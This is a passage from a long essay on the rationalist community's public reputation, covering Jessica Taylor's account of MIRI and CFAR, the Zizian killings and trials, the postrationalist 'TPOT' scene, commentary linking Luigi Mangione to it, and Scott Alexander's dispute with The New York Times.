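By Taylor's account, MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect human-level AI soon. Researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on. Colleagues discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, saying that a serious public conversation about it might make AI arrive sooner. When she doubted that AI was close, someone in the community told her she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at reasoning about reasoning. She later added that Yudkowsky would reject that way of arguing. She also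 asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR at the time, replied that this had been some people's plan, but that there was usually room for people who didn't change themselves.

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break after taking psychedelics as part of an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once. She believed she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed large parts of the world with demonic powers. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, followed by months of severe depression. She knew of at least three other people in her immediate social circle who had gone into psychiatric institutions. She thought her delusion was understandable, because people around her had encouraged her for more than a year to consider that a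 blog post could destroy the world, and she came to believe her thoughts could too.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied with another explanation. He wrote that most, and maybe all, of the people who became psychotic had been involved with either a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who now considered it corrupt, or what Alexander regarded as a splinter of that circle. He said Vassar's circle urged people to break free of a corrupt society, often with psychedelics, and discouraged them from seeking psychiatric treatment. He admitted that he didn't have hard evidence for all of this. Taylor responded that December in *Occupational Infohazards*, where she wrote that his comment had brought her post down from above 200 points in readers' votes to 61, while the comment had reached 382.

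Other people from MIRI and CFAR accepted that Taylor was reporting her experience honestly but disputed the comparison with Leverage. One former employee of both organizations, who was close to someone who had worked at Leverage, was confident that the harm at Leverage had been more widespread and of a different kind. The same person noticed that MIRI and CFAR staff were discussing the criticism openly, whereas Leverage's employees had mostly tried to manage its reputation.

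Alexander's explanation and Taylor's could both be true. Alexander agreed that Vassar's circle had recruited from the people around MIRI and CFAR, and a frightening, secretive workplace would have made some of them easier to recruit. Nobody knows how many breakdowns to expect among young people who take a lot of psychedelics and believe the world may end, so nobody can say how much of the blame belongs to Vassar's circle and how much to the workplace.

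Taylor rejected the institutions but kept much of the rest of rationalism. She didn't regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google, and she still considered Yudkowsky a philosopher of world-historical importance, though a lesser one than Kant. She objected to calling Leverage or MIRI a cult because she thought ordinary companies often do similar damage to their employees. She said executives had discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand", but she meant the brand of MIRI and CFAR.

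Outsiders were less careful about the distinction. Bloomberg News reported on abuse in the community in March 2023, and a thread about it on the effective altruists' forum had "LessWrong and rationalist communities" in its title. A commenter there linked to Taylor's post. Taylor had complained about two nonprofits with a few dozen employees, but the title covered everyone who used the name, including people in other countries who had never met anyone from MIRI.

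### "Here's the exit"

In "Here's the exit", a 2022 LessWrong post, CFAR co-founder Valentine Smith argued that many people who worried about AI were caught in something like an addiction. In his account, they carried emotional pain unrelated to AI, and the end of the world gave them a reason for feeling terrible. Thinking about it distracted them from the pain without relieving it, so they kept going back, as an alcoholic does to drink. Smith described this as a game with Yudkowsky as the gamesmaster, and he urged his readers to get sober.

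Several commenters recognised themselves. One wrote that this would once have been tremendously good advice for them, and that they still thought AI might kill everyone. Others had never felt this way but still expected AI to wipe out humanity. A more hostile reader pointed out that Smith's argument would work against anything a person cares about, including the Boston Red Sox, since anyone who objects can be dismissed as addicted. Some objected to the choice Smith seemed to offer between quitting the game and staying drunk, because people have always done good work while still sorting out their feelings. Smith answered that he wasn't asking anybody to heal completely before working on AI risk, but he thought there was basically no point in working on it until they had dealt with this one pattern.

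His critics had the stronger argument, because a person's reasons for fearing AI have no bearing on whether it is dangerous, and a calm person could make the same forecast. But the post's description of what the community's outlook did to some of its members matches Taylor's account, and its author had helped build one of the institutions she criticised.

Smith's departure was odd because he announced it on the community's main forum and stayed to argue in the comments. One critic recalled him saying that he had tried for years to phrase things the way rationalists wanted and had given up. Other people with similar complaints moved to a new scene known as the postrationalists. Smith, like Taylor, was writing for insiders, in a vocabulary that would have meant little to anyone else. These posts may have hurt the reputations of MIRI, CFAR or Yudkowsky among people who knew them, but they can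 hardly have changed what a legislator or a newspaper reader thought of the word "rationalist".

### The Zizians

News of the killings reached a much larger audience. The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists nicknamed after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had moved in the same Berkeley circles as Taylor. LaSota and her friends decided that CFAR was corrupt and split off. Taylor also thought CFAR was corrupt and tried to start her own splinter group. She thought LaSota's group attracted people already prone to extreme guilt and did nothing to ease it, and she connected two suicides with the group.

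The break was public by 2019, when several members of the group came to a CFAR event in masks to hand out pamphlets against CFAR and MIRI. The managers of the camp hosting the event called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested the protesters. A CFAR executive had called the police about the group before. Taylor heard at first that somebody close to CFAR had reported a gun, but the protesters didn't have one. She considered the protesters' methods needlessly risky, but the episode made her more afraid of what might happen to critics.

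The first death came in November 2022, when tenants belonging to the group attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, with a sword in Vallejo, California. Lind survived and shot one of them, Emma Borhanian, dead. At the end of that year, the parents of another associate were killed at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind was killed in January 2025, when he was due to be the main witness against his attackers, and prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with the murder. Three days later David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, stopped a car on a highway in Vermont. He and a passenger in the car, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in the gunfight that followed. The six deaths that news reports usually link to the Zizians include two members of the group, Borhanian and Bauckholt.

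The courts have moved slowly. Teresa Youngblut, who was driving the car in Vermont, could be sentenced to death if a jury convicts her of killing Maland. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Alan Keays, 2026) describes a hearing in late September 2026, the first in the case for more than a year. Judge Christina Reiss was unhappy with how slowly prosecutors were sharing evidence, told both sides to agree on a schedule for pretrial motions, and set another hearing for November 23. Youngblut's lawyer had complained in July that he had been waiting 18 months for the evidence. He feared that recordings on officers' personal phones might disappear, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). He also saw "reasons to question the accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts of the shooting, as Keays (2026) reported in *‘Substantial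 concerns’*.

LaSota faces lesser charges in Maryland. In January 2026 she appeared at a state hearing on trespassing, gun and drug charges. Justin Fenton (2026) reported on November 12 in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself in a separate federal gun case.

### Why such groups form

Brennan's essay is the most detailed attempt by a rationalist to explain the Zizians and groups like them. Brennan talked to ten people who had been associated with groups in or near the community, including Leverage, the Zizians and Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose leader, Brent Dill, has been accused of rape. Brennan also consulted people who remembered the community's early days. Some of the interviewees were Brennan's exes and former clients, and one was the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Brennan admits being closer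 to the subject than most journalists would be, and thinks this won the trust of people who are often hostile to outsiders.

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that came out of the community, some of them harmless. Brennan thinks they arise partly because Yudkowsky's Sequences implicitly promise that readers can learn an art of thinking that will solve their problems and make them part of a small elite who shape the future. Some of the people this attracts want a trustworthy authority to remake them and assign them a part in saving humanity. Instead they find ordinary people whose mental techniques are mostly available from an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Those who are disappointed may look for someone who promises more. Many are also mentally ill, unemployed or cut off from their families, so they have little to fall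 back on if a group they join turns out badly.

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their groups' beliefs had caused the damage. Standard explanations for cults focus instead on vulnerable recruits and manipulative leaders, and many academics treat a cult's beliefs as secondary. Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously", meaning they notice what a belief implies and act on it, and who have "agency", meaning they pursue their goals even when that requires unusual behaviour or breaking rules. Someone with both qualities can do a great deal of harm if they adopt a bad idea.

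In the Zizians' case, Brennan blames an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. It resembles a reasonable argument about blackmail. If other people can predict that you'll give in to threats, they have a reason to threaten you, so you may be better off being someone who never gives in, even when resisting does you more harm than giving in would. Brennan says the Zizians concluded that one should always escalate when threatened. But such a policy can only deter people who know about it, and an elderly landlord or an agent at a traffic stop would not have known. Brennan's best evidence that the theory mattered is that members argued for it coherently for years before anybody was hurt. Snyder also seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, which would have given her few opportunities to control him.

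The groups that stayed healthy had some outside measure of success. Mike Blume arrived at Benton House, the first rationalist group house, depressed and out of work. He learned to program and got a job, while believing that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. CFAR tested its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help. The members of the troubled groups talked mostly about psychology and each other. One member remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether taking the last chip signalled an intention to betray one's comrades. Taylor had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, suggesting that people in such circles discuss less psychology and more sociology, which has facts that outsiders can check.

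Brennan thinks fear of AI made all this worse. If humanity is about to go extinct, being a nurse or a novelist can seem pointless, yet most people can't get a job in AI safety. Some of them attach themselves to any project that claims to help, or spend years trying to repair their own minds so they can be useful.

Brennan raises several good reasons for doubt. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else and that their disasters are only more interesting to talk about. Brennan doesn't refute this, and couldn't with ten interviews, since nobody has counted the abusive groups among, say, Bay Area meditators or start-up founders. Taylor believed that start-ups in San Francisco regularly become cult-like, and Brennan agrees that the local taste for very long conversations about feelings is much older than LessWrong. The Zizians also have no former members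 to interview, so Brennan calls everything in the essay about their internal life speculative, but a few lines later states as fact that they fought the police because of their decision theory. Youngblut's lawyer is still disputing what happened on that highway. Brennan's comparison of healthy and unhealthy groups is more convincing because it relies on accounts from people who were there.

### The name after the killings

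To explain where the Zizians came from, reporters who profiled them in early 2025 had to describe the rationalists, their workshops and their fear of AI. Few Americans had heard of the community, so many readers probably first learned of it in connection with the Zizians. The association may not have lasted in the same form. The Zizians soon had a name of their own, and by November 2026 Fenton's headline could refer to a "Zizian cult leader" without mentioning rationalists. Keays's headline in September mentioned only the border agent.

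Brennan treated the Zizians as the rationalist community's problem, though rationalists could fairly reply that the group had broken with them years before and had picketed their events. The essay ends by advising rationalists to stay friends with people whose groups are going wrong, since attacking a group drives its members further in, and to stop treating those who can't work in AI safety as if their lives were pointless. It also suggests talking more about things a person shouldn't do even when there seems to be a very good argument for them, "like murder". This was more honest than disowning LaSota, but it also put "rationalist" and "cults" together in the title of an essay by a rationalist, where people who want to dismiss warnings about AI can find it.

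It's hard to find anyone who lost a job or a grant because of the killings, though people who stay away from the movement because of them would rarely say so. Aaronson, who feared ridicule, began calling himself a rationalist less than five months after the shooting in Vermont. This is some evidence that the Zizians hadn't made the word unusable in respectable company, since a professor that sensitive to other people's opinion would surely have noticed.

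The attacks on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 pose a different danger to people who warn about AI. Anyone who wants to blame a movement for violence against the head of OpenAI will look first at people who fear or oppose the technology, and "doomer" describes them more directly than "rationalist" does. The Zizians are accused of killing people who had nothing to do with building AI, so their crimes can be connected with AI safety only through their former associates, who are usually called rationalists. An attack on an AI executive can therefore damage the reputation of campaigners with no ties to Berkeley's rationalist community, which is where the Zizian killings have done most of their harm to reputations.

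## The postrationalists and "this part of Twitter"

Some rationalists who lost patience with the community now call themselves postrationalists, or "postrats". They think LessWrong's methods are useful but neglect intuition, the body and the need for meaning. Most of them found each other on Twitter (now X), where people call their circle TPOT, short for "this part of Twitter". Valentine Smith, who urged LessWrong's readers to sober up about AI, associated with the same group.

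The name "postrationalist" offers a rough test of whether the word "rationalist" put outsiders off, because many of the people who adopted the new name had read the same things and had the same friends and history as those who didn't. If the word was the problem, postrationalists should have had an easier time. They escaped the rationalists' reputation for coldness but soon gained one for mysticism, and in December 2024 commentators connected them with the killing of a health insurance executive.

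### From a Berkeley book club to Twitter

*A Short History of Postrationality* is a talk by Gordon, a founder of the scene, who thinks he got his friends using the word. Around 2014 or 2015, at a house party in Berkeley, he talked with Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii about Robert Kegan, a psychologist who describes how adults grow through successive ways of making sense of the world. Gordon and Ashkii kept talking until sunrise. The friends then started a book club that met every two or three weeks, mostly as an excuse for more conversation.

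They complained that many of their friends had taken the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops and still weren't achieving their goals, or as Gordon put it, "all of our friends still kind of sucked". He thought these friends had learned to reason about their lives on paper without learning to live differently.

The club read *The Inner Game of Tennis*, a 1970s sports manual that Gordon considers a book about Zen in disguise. It read *Impro*, Keith Johnstone's guide to improvised theatre, for its material on trances and on actors who put on a mask and seem to become the character. Members also studied the manual for an interview that assesses a person's stage of development in Kegan's system, and practised the interview on each other. They followed *Meaningness*, a book that David Chapman was publishing on his website, and Ribbonfarm, a blog written mainly by Venkatesh Rao and Sarah Perry.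 Through Ribbonfarm they found people who had reached similar conclusions without having been part of LessWrong.

Gordon's memory of the dates isn't perfect. One reader reminded him that Scott Alexander's 2014 map of the rationalist internet already included Chapman and the Ribbonfarm writers, and that Darcey Riley had published a table of contents for postrationality the same year. Gordon admitted he had forgotten Riley's post and asked people to treat his account as one data point. The Berkeley club was probably one of several places where the idea developed.

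The club faded as its members got on with their lives, and the conversation moved to Twitter. The internet-culture site Know Your Meme dates the use of "postrat" for a group of Twitter accounts to at least 2016. The group grew around the time of the pandemic. Tara Isabella Burton's *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, 2023) describes how Twitter's recommendations put newcomers in touch with old-school rationalists while lockdowns drove them all into group chats and Zoom rooms. In September 2020 Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, proclaimed the "dawn of the metatribe", a wider network of people who were both scientific and spiritual and belonged to no political side.

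Many of the best-known accounts are anonymous, and it can be hard to tell when they are joking. One man Burton interviewed, whom she calls Vogel, had advised his followers to get over their fear of missing out by contemplating the love stories of their rodent-like ancestors. TPOT consists of people who follow one another and has no membership. They also meet in person, often at gatherings called Vibecamps. In June 2023 they argued on Twitter about how awkward some Vibecamp attendees had been.

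### What the two sides disagree about

Rationalists and postrationalists both use explicit arguments and hunches, but they disagree about which should take priority. Rationalists treat a hunch as evidence and use explicit reasoning to decide how much weight to give it. Gordon calls the alternative "integration". He regards reasoning as one skill among several, and thinks people have to absorb what they know until they can act on it without working it out each time.

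Gordon accuses the typical rationalist of being a secret logical positivist. He describes logical positivism, an early twentieth-century philosophical movement, as the hope of explaining the whole world from first principles in logical or mathematical terms. Philosophers had largely abandoned it by the 1960s. Many rationalists say they reject it too, but Gordon thinks they still act as if it were true. He says he used to do the same, and saw no need to experience things directly when he could think hard about them.

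Alterman reached a similar position through effective altruism. He had given up creative work and chosen friends for their usefulness in reducing the risk of human extinction. This felt to him like a "vitamin deficiency", but he accepted it as necessary for thinking clearly and saving lives. Depression and a stomach illness then left him unable to work for several years, and he concluded that he had needed the things he gave up. He told Burton that intuition is also a powerful way of finding out what is true, and that many rationalists ignored it because they associated it with "woo", their word for anything mystical.

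Chapman and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about whether one framework fits all problems. Chapman treats formal methods such as probability theory as a box of tools, each suited to some jobs and useless for others. Yudkowsky replied that some of them are more like laws. Thermodynamics still holds during a game of tennis, though a player would be foolish to think about it in the middle of a rally. In the same way, he thinks, probability theory can set the standard for good reasoning even when nobody could do the sums. But he also wrote that people are better off if they can think in terms of both tools and laws. Neither man thinks people should always reason by explicit calculation, and their remaining disagreement is a fairly narrow philosophical one about whether all good reasoning has to meet a single standard.

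Rationalists and postrationalists differ more visibly over ritual and religion. Rationalists have a ritual called the Secular Solstice. At one in New York in 2018, Burton watched people put out battery-operated candles that stood for superstitions. The room was supposed to be completely dark, but one candle stayed lit while the participants reflected on death, the non-existence of God and the scientific projects that might one day defeat death. The ceremony expressed what most of them presumably already believed. Postrationalists will try Tarot, Buddhist practice or a ritual somebody designed for them without first deciding whether the beliefs behind it are true.

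Chapman defends this on philosophical grounds. He holds that meaning is real but indefinite, neither handed down by a god or law of nature nor simply made up by people. Perry doesn't expect any single system of ritual to last forever, but hopes to identify the "micronutrients" in ritual that people need and find new ways to supply them. Vogel was looking for something like this. He was a pastor's son who had lost his faith, and he ran a rationalist reading group in Seattle and spent time with enthusiasts of historical swordsmanship. He was badly depressed, and beauty seemed out of reach until he read Nietzsche.

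Burton sympathises with people like Vogel but argues that postrationalists are more individualistic than they like to admit, because they mostly ask what a religion can do for them and treat its truth as irrelevant or out of date. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a Catholic convert who once worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, compared their attitude to trying religion as a recreational drug. Many atheist rationalists would agree with her on this point, because they also think it matters whether God exists.

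### A job in another city

To see how much of this affects a decision, suppose a research group in Berkeley offers a position to Maya, a programmer in Chicago who has a steady job and lives near her sister.

As a rationalist, Maya might start by rating the outcomes from 0 to 10. Staying is a 6. Moving is a 10 if it goes well and a 2 if it goes badly, and she thinks it has a 60% chance of going well. The expected value of moving is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so she should move.

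But whenever Maya pictures the move, she feels dread. A careful rationalist would count the dread as evidence. Suppose she guesses that she would feel this way before 30% of the moves that turn out well and 60% of those that turn out badly. Using Bayes' theorem, she multiplies the odds of success, which were 3 to 2, by 30/60. The new odds are 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43%. The expected value of moving drops to about 5.4, so she should now stay. Since this result depends on rough guesses, she would also talk to people who had made similar moves and ask the group for a month's trial.

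A postrationalist friend would point out that Maya made up the 30% and the 60%, and might suspect that she had already decided and was only using the arithmetic to justify her choice. The friend would be more interested in the 10. Maya may have rated Berkeley so highly because everyone she knows admires the people who work there, and her dread may be the first sign that she doesn't want that life. She could learn more by noticing how she feels in Berkeley and in her sister's kitchen than by improving her estimates. If she does leave, the friend might also suggest a farewell ceremony, while a rationalist would suggest writing down her prediction and checking it in a year.

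Both would probably approve of the trial month. They would disagree if Maya returned with excellent reports of the job but felt the same dread. The rationalist would ask whether feelings like this have been right before, since she has never moved for work and has had no chance to learn when her gut is wrong. The postrationalist would be more willing to decide based on the feeling. Maya could reason herself into a life she hates if she follows the rationalist, but with the postrationalist's advice she might mistake ordinary nerves for wisdom and never leave Chicago.

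### The rationalists' replies

In December 2020 Yudkowsky mocked people who complained that critics had failed to summarise the postrationalist thesis. "WHAT thesis", he wrote, adding that they were "way too post to have a shared thesis".

*Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021) disagrees with him and tries to answer three ideas that it estimates cover about 90% of what postrationalists believe. John David Pressman apparently wrote it, since the author quotes one of his tweets as their own. He isn't a loyal defender of the community and thinks its heyday is over. He thinks people leave because they find it either too extreme or not extreme enough, and he puts himself in the second group.

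One of the three ideas is that it can be rational to believe something false. In the writer Sonya Mann's version, accurate beliefs help you only where a mistake would hurt you, and elsewhere you do better with whatever beliefs are fashionable. Pressman concedes a good deal of this. He calls Yudkowsky's promise that rationality would help people win at life one of the biggest mistakes in the Sequences, because successful methods spread. A training regime that wins at one Olympics soon becomes what everyone does. But he rejects the conclusion that people are better off not knowing. During the 2008 housing crash he saw adults ignore problems that were hurting them and everyone around them, and he thinks such evasion is far worse when a newborn depends on the person doing it. That is a good moral reason to care about the truth, but it doesn't rebut Mann, who was writing about self-interest.

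Another idea is that there are no universal laws of thought or nature. Pressman answers with a result from information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending data. No method can shorten every possible record of coin flips without losing information. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, eight flips can produce 256 records, but there are only 255 shorter strings of ones and zeros, even counting the empty string. At least two records would have to share the same short version, and nobody could tell which one it stood for. Pressman argues that this must hold in any universe worth thinking about.

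The proof is sound, but Chapman already allows that elementary mathematics may be perfectly objective. Pressman agrees that people could not reliably work out how to live from any theory they could carry in their heads. His better argument is that general principles reduce how much people have to memorise and let ordinary people check what specialists tell them. He imagines builders who have to memorise long lists of structures that stood or fell, and who can drop most of the lists once they understand some physics. If all knowledge were local, he writes, the public would be at the mercy of whoever had had time to learn the details.

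The remaining idea is a Buddhist or nearly Buddhist complaint that the rationalist outlook is too grim and too concerned with usefulness. Pressman's essay is an unfinished draft, and here it gives more of a history than a rebuttal. Rationalists used to spend hours trying to find each other's blind spots. They started with errors that all people make, but the hardest to fix were personal, so therapy and meditation were an obvious next step. Pressman is angry about where this led, having seen friends become psychotic after taking too many psychedelics and trying meditation practices they only half understood. Still, he admits it would be "boneheaded" to offer rationality as the replacement.

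A member of Gordon's audience raised a different objection. If rationality is the art of winning, then anything that works is rational by definition, and postrationality is only a new label for it. Gordon, who said he had answered this many times, accepts that an ideal version of rationality would include everything he cares about, but says it isn't what rationalists practise. This turns a philosophical dispute into a question about how a few thousand people behave, which nobody has measured. Gordon hasn't measured his own progress either. He says his average day has gone from a three or four out of ten to a nine over fifteen years, and he gives Buddhism much of the credit, though some people's anxiety goes away with age alone.

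In 2026 a LessWrong user who had met a limited number of postrationalists criticized them more bluntly. The user thought that some reason just as rationalists do, while others use common sense part of the time, but not when it would improve on rationalist methods. The rest, in the user's view, have added astrology, karma or UFOs and become less accurate as a result. The user granted that the last two groups had better social skills, but attributed this to regression to the mean, because rationalists are so unusually awkward that almost any other group will seem charming by comparison. Someone else replied that the typical postrationalist was more like a rationalist who had learned to act on knowledge they couldn't yet put into words. Gordon agreed with the critic, at least about the current scene, and had no great faith in how postrationalists reason either.

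### What the new name achieved

Gordon regretted the word "postrationality" almost as soon as he had coined it, because it covers both people who have mastered rationalist methods and found their limits and people who distrust thinking altogether. Either may advise a friend to listen to their body, and an outsider can't easily tell them apart. He had modelled the word on "postmodernism", which he believes collapsed for the same reason, after people who had never understood modernism took it up. He also complained of "grifters" in the scene, though he wondered whether that was ungenerous.

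Critics have long said that people who call themselves "rationalist" claim an achievement they may not have earned. "Postrationalist" goes further by implying that the person has already mastered rationality and moved on. It is also hard to explain without mentioning the rationalists. *Rationalist community*, an encyclopedia article, lists "post-rationalist" and "TPOT" beside "rationalist-adjacent" among the names used by people who depart from typical rationalist beliefs. "This part of Twitter" does better in this respect because the phrase doesn't describe what its members believe.

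In an older LessWrong discussion of postrationality, one user suspected that the new name was a way of coping with disappointment. By calling themselves postrationalists, people could leave the failures attached to the old label instead of explaining why they weren't winning. Another user had learned a lot from the rationalists but was embarrassed that LessWrong comments came up first when somebody searched for their real name, so they were careful about which rationalist articles they shared under it. A name like "postrationalist" wouldn't have helped this person much, because they wanted to avoid any visible connection to the rationalists.

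The change brought an audience. Pressman estimated that postrationalists had hundreds of thousands of Twitter followers between them. When Burton wrote about the scene, eigenrobot had 43,000 followers. Many postrationalists also follow Zero H. P. Lovecraft, who rejects the label and had 98,000. People could enjoy these accounts without having read the Sequences or having an opinion about AI, so the scene attracted people the rationalists might never have reached, including the people Gordon wished had stayed away.

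### Luigi Mangione

On December 4, 2024, Luigi Mangione shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan. He admitted it in August 2026, when he pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges. Miller (2026) reports in *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* that a judge will sentence him on December 18, and that his lawyers want the state case thrown out, arguing that it would prosecute him twice for the same event.

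Police arrested Mangione five days after the shooting, and commentators immediately began searching his social media accounts for an ideology. The journalist Robert Evans called him the first "grey tribe shooter", using Scott Alexander's name for libertarian-leaning, secular, technology-minded people who fit neither the American left nor the right. Know Your Meme's *What Is 'TPOT' On Twitter?* (2024), published the day after the arrest, explained the scene to readers who had seen its name in connection with the case. Dodds (2024), in *The 'grey tribe' leanings of alleged murderer Mangione*, described him as fascinated by AI and decision theory, and said he liked technology but not smartphones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The mysterious ideology of Luigi Mangione* (2024), other observers called him "TPOT adjacent".

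The evidence for a connection was weak. Mangione followed Joe Rogan, the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and the columnist Ezra Klein. He was interested in rationalism, effective altruism, self-improvement and the harm done by phones. Gurwinder Bhogal, a writer who talked to him online for two hours that May, told the Los Angeles Times that Mangione seemed isolated and had urged him to set up group calls about rationalism, Stoicism and effective altruism. The calls never took place. Bhogal's account is the best evidence that Mangione was connected with such a community, but it suggests he was still looking for one.

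The journalist Max Read also placed Mangione close to the grey tribe and TPOT, but thought his opinions were near the average for a white man in his twenties who works in technology. Read said none of this explained the shooting, and thought a mental breakdown, possibly related to back pain, was much more likely to have played a part than self-improvement podcasts. Two extremism researchers made similar points to the Los Angeles Times. Brian Levin emphasised a grievance combined with personal distress, and Mary Beth Altier said that people who commit political violence increasingly act on a single issue and don't belong to a larger movement. Mangione's note was about the cost of American health care.

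TPOT's association with Mangione was much weaker than the rationalists' with the Zizians, whose leader had moved in the same Berkeley circles as people from rationalist institutions. Observers applied the labels, though some TPOT members publicly wondered whether to count Mangione as one of their own, which probably strengthened the association. There is no sign that anyone in the scene lost work or money because of the labels. Know Your Meme's explainer has 7,862 views, very few compared with the attention the killing received.

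Without the name TPOT, commentators could still have used "grey tribe", a term that traces directly to Alexander and the rationalists. Some used both. People who knew enough to connect TPOT with the rationalists still did so despite the new name, and most of the public knew of neither group.

### The scene now, and its view of AI

Gordon says that the scene has splintered and is now too big to be one thing. Many of its members write on Substack, and a map of the social network Bluesky in early 2023 already showed a TPOT cluster. Gordon is revising a book, *Fundamental Uncertainty*, and an online group called Integral Altruism invited him to give his talk. The scene also still overlaps with the rationalists. Aella, who defended the norms of established rationalist communities after the revelations about Leverage, is on Know Your Meme's list of prominent people in TPOT.

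No survey seems to have asked postrationalists how likely they think it is that AI will kill everyone, so the evidence about their views comes from individuals. Burton lists the rationalists' focus on AI among the things that disillusioned postrationalists. Vogel complained to her that people now relate to history only through projects such as geopolitics or "trying to build the right kind of AI", which leaves their spirits out of it. Alterman objected to having organised his friendships around preventing extinction, which does not imply that he thought extinction unlikely.

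In January 2021 Qiaochu Yuan, a mathematician who has called the rationalists an unhealthy cult, tweeted that the "esoteric meaning" of "postrationalist" was a person recovering from the rationalists' "totalizing memes". These are ideas that take over a person's whole life. He added that recovery was especially hard because you can't refute these ideas by saying that human-level AI is impossible. He was trying to stop an idea from ruling his life while accepting that part of it might be true.

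Gordon still takes the technical problem of AI alignment seriously, but his philosophy makes him less hopeful about solving it by proving that an AI will be good for humanity. When a reader told him that the failure of logical positivism makes little practical difference, he gave alignment as the exception. Such a proof would have to define concepts that people normally leave vague, because people share enough assumptions to understand each other and an AI may not share them.

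## Astral Codex Ten and rationalist writing on Substack

Unlike the postrationalists, Scott Alexander never renounced the community or its name. In 2020 and 2021 he gave up his anonymity and his job in a dispute with *The New York Times*. The newspaper then described his blog as the centre of a group called the Rationalists and associated it with racism. He ended up with a larger income and probably a larger audience. Some writers took up rationalist habits, such as putting numerical probabilities on predictions, without joining the community. Some rationalist vocabulary also reached people who may never have heard of the community.

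### The dispute with *The New York Times*

In early 2020 Alexander learned that the *Times* wanted to write about him. According to his *Statement on New York Times Article* (2021), the paper at first said it was interested in his early warnings about the coronavirus. It had also found out his surname, which he kept off the blog, and intended to print it. As a psychiatrist, he thought it would interfere with his patients' care if they could read his daily thoughts about everything, including psychiatry. He was also afraid of stalkers.

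The *Times* wouldn't agree to leave out Scott Alexander's real name, so in June 2020 he deleted more than 1,500 posts and put up one explaining why, which about 513,000 people read. Aaronson recalls in *A grand anticlimax* (2021) that 8,000 people, himself included, signed a petition asking the paper to respect Alexander's wishes. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, wrote to the paper's technology editor as a friend of Alexander's.

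The protest partly backfired. In a September update on Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that people had begun posting his real name all over Twitter to harass him, and that he now thought anonymity was a losing battle. He had agreed with his employer to leave gradually and was negotiating with Substack, a newsletter host that takes a share of subscription revenue. Substack had made him an "extremely generous offer", and he thought he would feel safer on a platform that promised to defend its writers.

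Scott Alexander launched his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021 under his real name, Scott Siskind. By then he had quit his job and lost a five-digit sum in advertising and donations, according to his first post, which appeared on LessWrong as *This was a triumph I'm making a note here, huge success*. He later started a low-cost psychiatric practice.

"Silicon Valley's Safe Space", by the technology reporter Cade Metz, came out in February and called Slate Star Codex the epicentre of the Rationalists and "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche". A passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* (2021) listed white supremacists and neo-fascists among the voices on the blog. The article said that in one post Alexander had sided with Charles Murray, whose book *The Bell Curve* connected IQ with race, and that he had described some feminists as something close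 to Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Alexander said it also portrayed him as a bad ally to women in technology and linked him to right-wing figures such as the investor Peter Thiel.

Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about a different issue. Both doubted that a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker could learn to code, and both wanted to guarantee poor people an income. He had made the Voldemort comparison in 2014, about a group of feminists he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal. He had since crossed it out and asked readers not to take it out of context. He stood by research suggesting that women are scarce in technology mainly because girls lose interest in it by high school, and he denied that women have less ability. He had met Thiel once, at a party, where they exchanged about two sentences.

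Matthew Yglesias, a liberal political writer, called the article terrible in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He thought its argument was that Silicon Valley was a hotbed of racism and sexism because influential people there read a blog containing views progressives dislike. But he added that it wasn't hard to find Alexander saying controversial things about race. In one post, for example, Alexander had argued that if people had given their bus fares to a malaria charity instead of spending them getting to Black Lives Matter protests, the money could have saved ten times as many black lives as the protests did.

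Critics of the article disagreed about why the *Times* had published it. Alexander thought the paper was punishing him for embarrassing it, and the libertarian magazine Reason called the article a "hit piece" in *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says About Media Gatekeeping* (2021). Tanner Greer considered the article a misrepresentation but found the idea that it was a punishment silly. In *The Framers and the Framed*, on his blog The Scholar's Stage (2021), he quoted the journalist Elizabeth Spiers, who had defended the paper and said that its staff weren't thinking about Alexander. Greer thought a busy reporter had met a community he barely understood and made it fit a story his editors already wanted. He contrasted the article with one in the *New Yorker* the previous summer, which he thought had criticised the rationalists without causing an uproar because its writer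 had researched them properly.

Metz defended his reporting three years later in an interview with ZMD (2024), *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. When pressed on the Murray passage, he answered that what he wrote was true and that he had a great deal of reporting behind it. He said that Alexander and the community often danced around race and IQ. He had found Alexander's surname in less than five minutes, and he thought readers were entitled to know who such an influential writer was. He said that whether publicity violated Alexander's professional ethics as a psychiatrist was "his issue, not mine".

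His defence of the Murray passage is weak. The article said that Alexander had sided with Murray in one post and had mentioned Murray's view of black people's intelligence in another. Both statements were accurate, but most readers would conclude that the two men agreed about race, when the post in which Alexander sided with Murray was about poverty.

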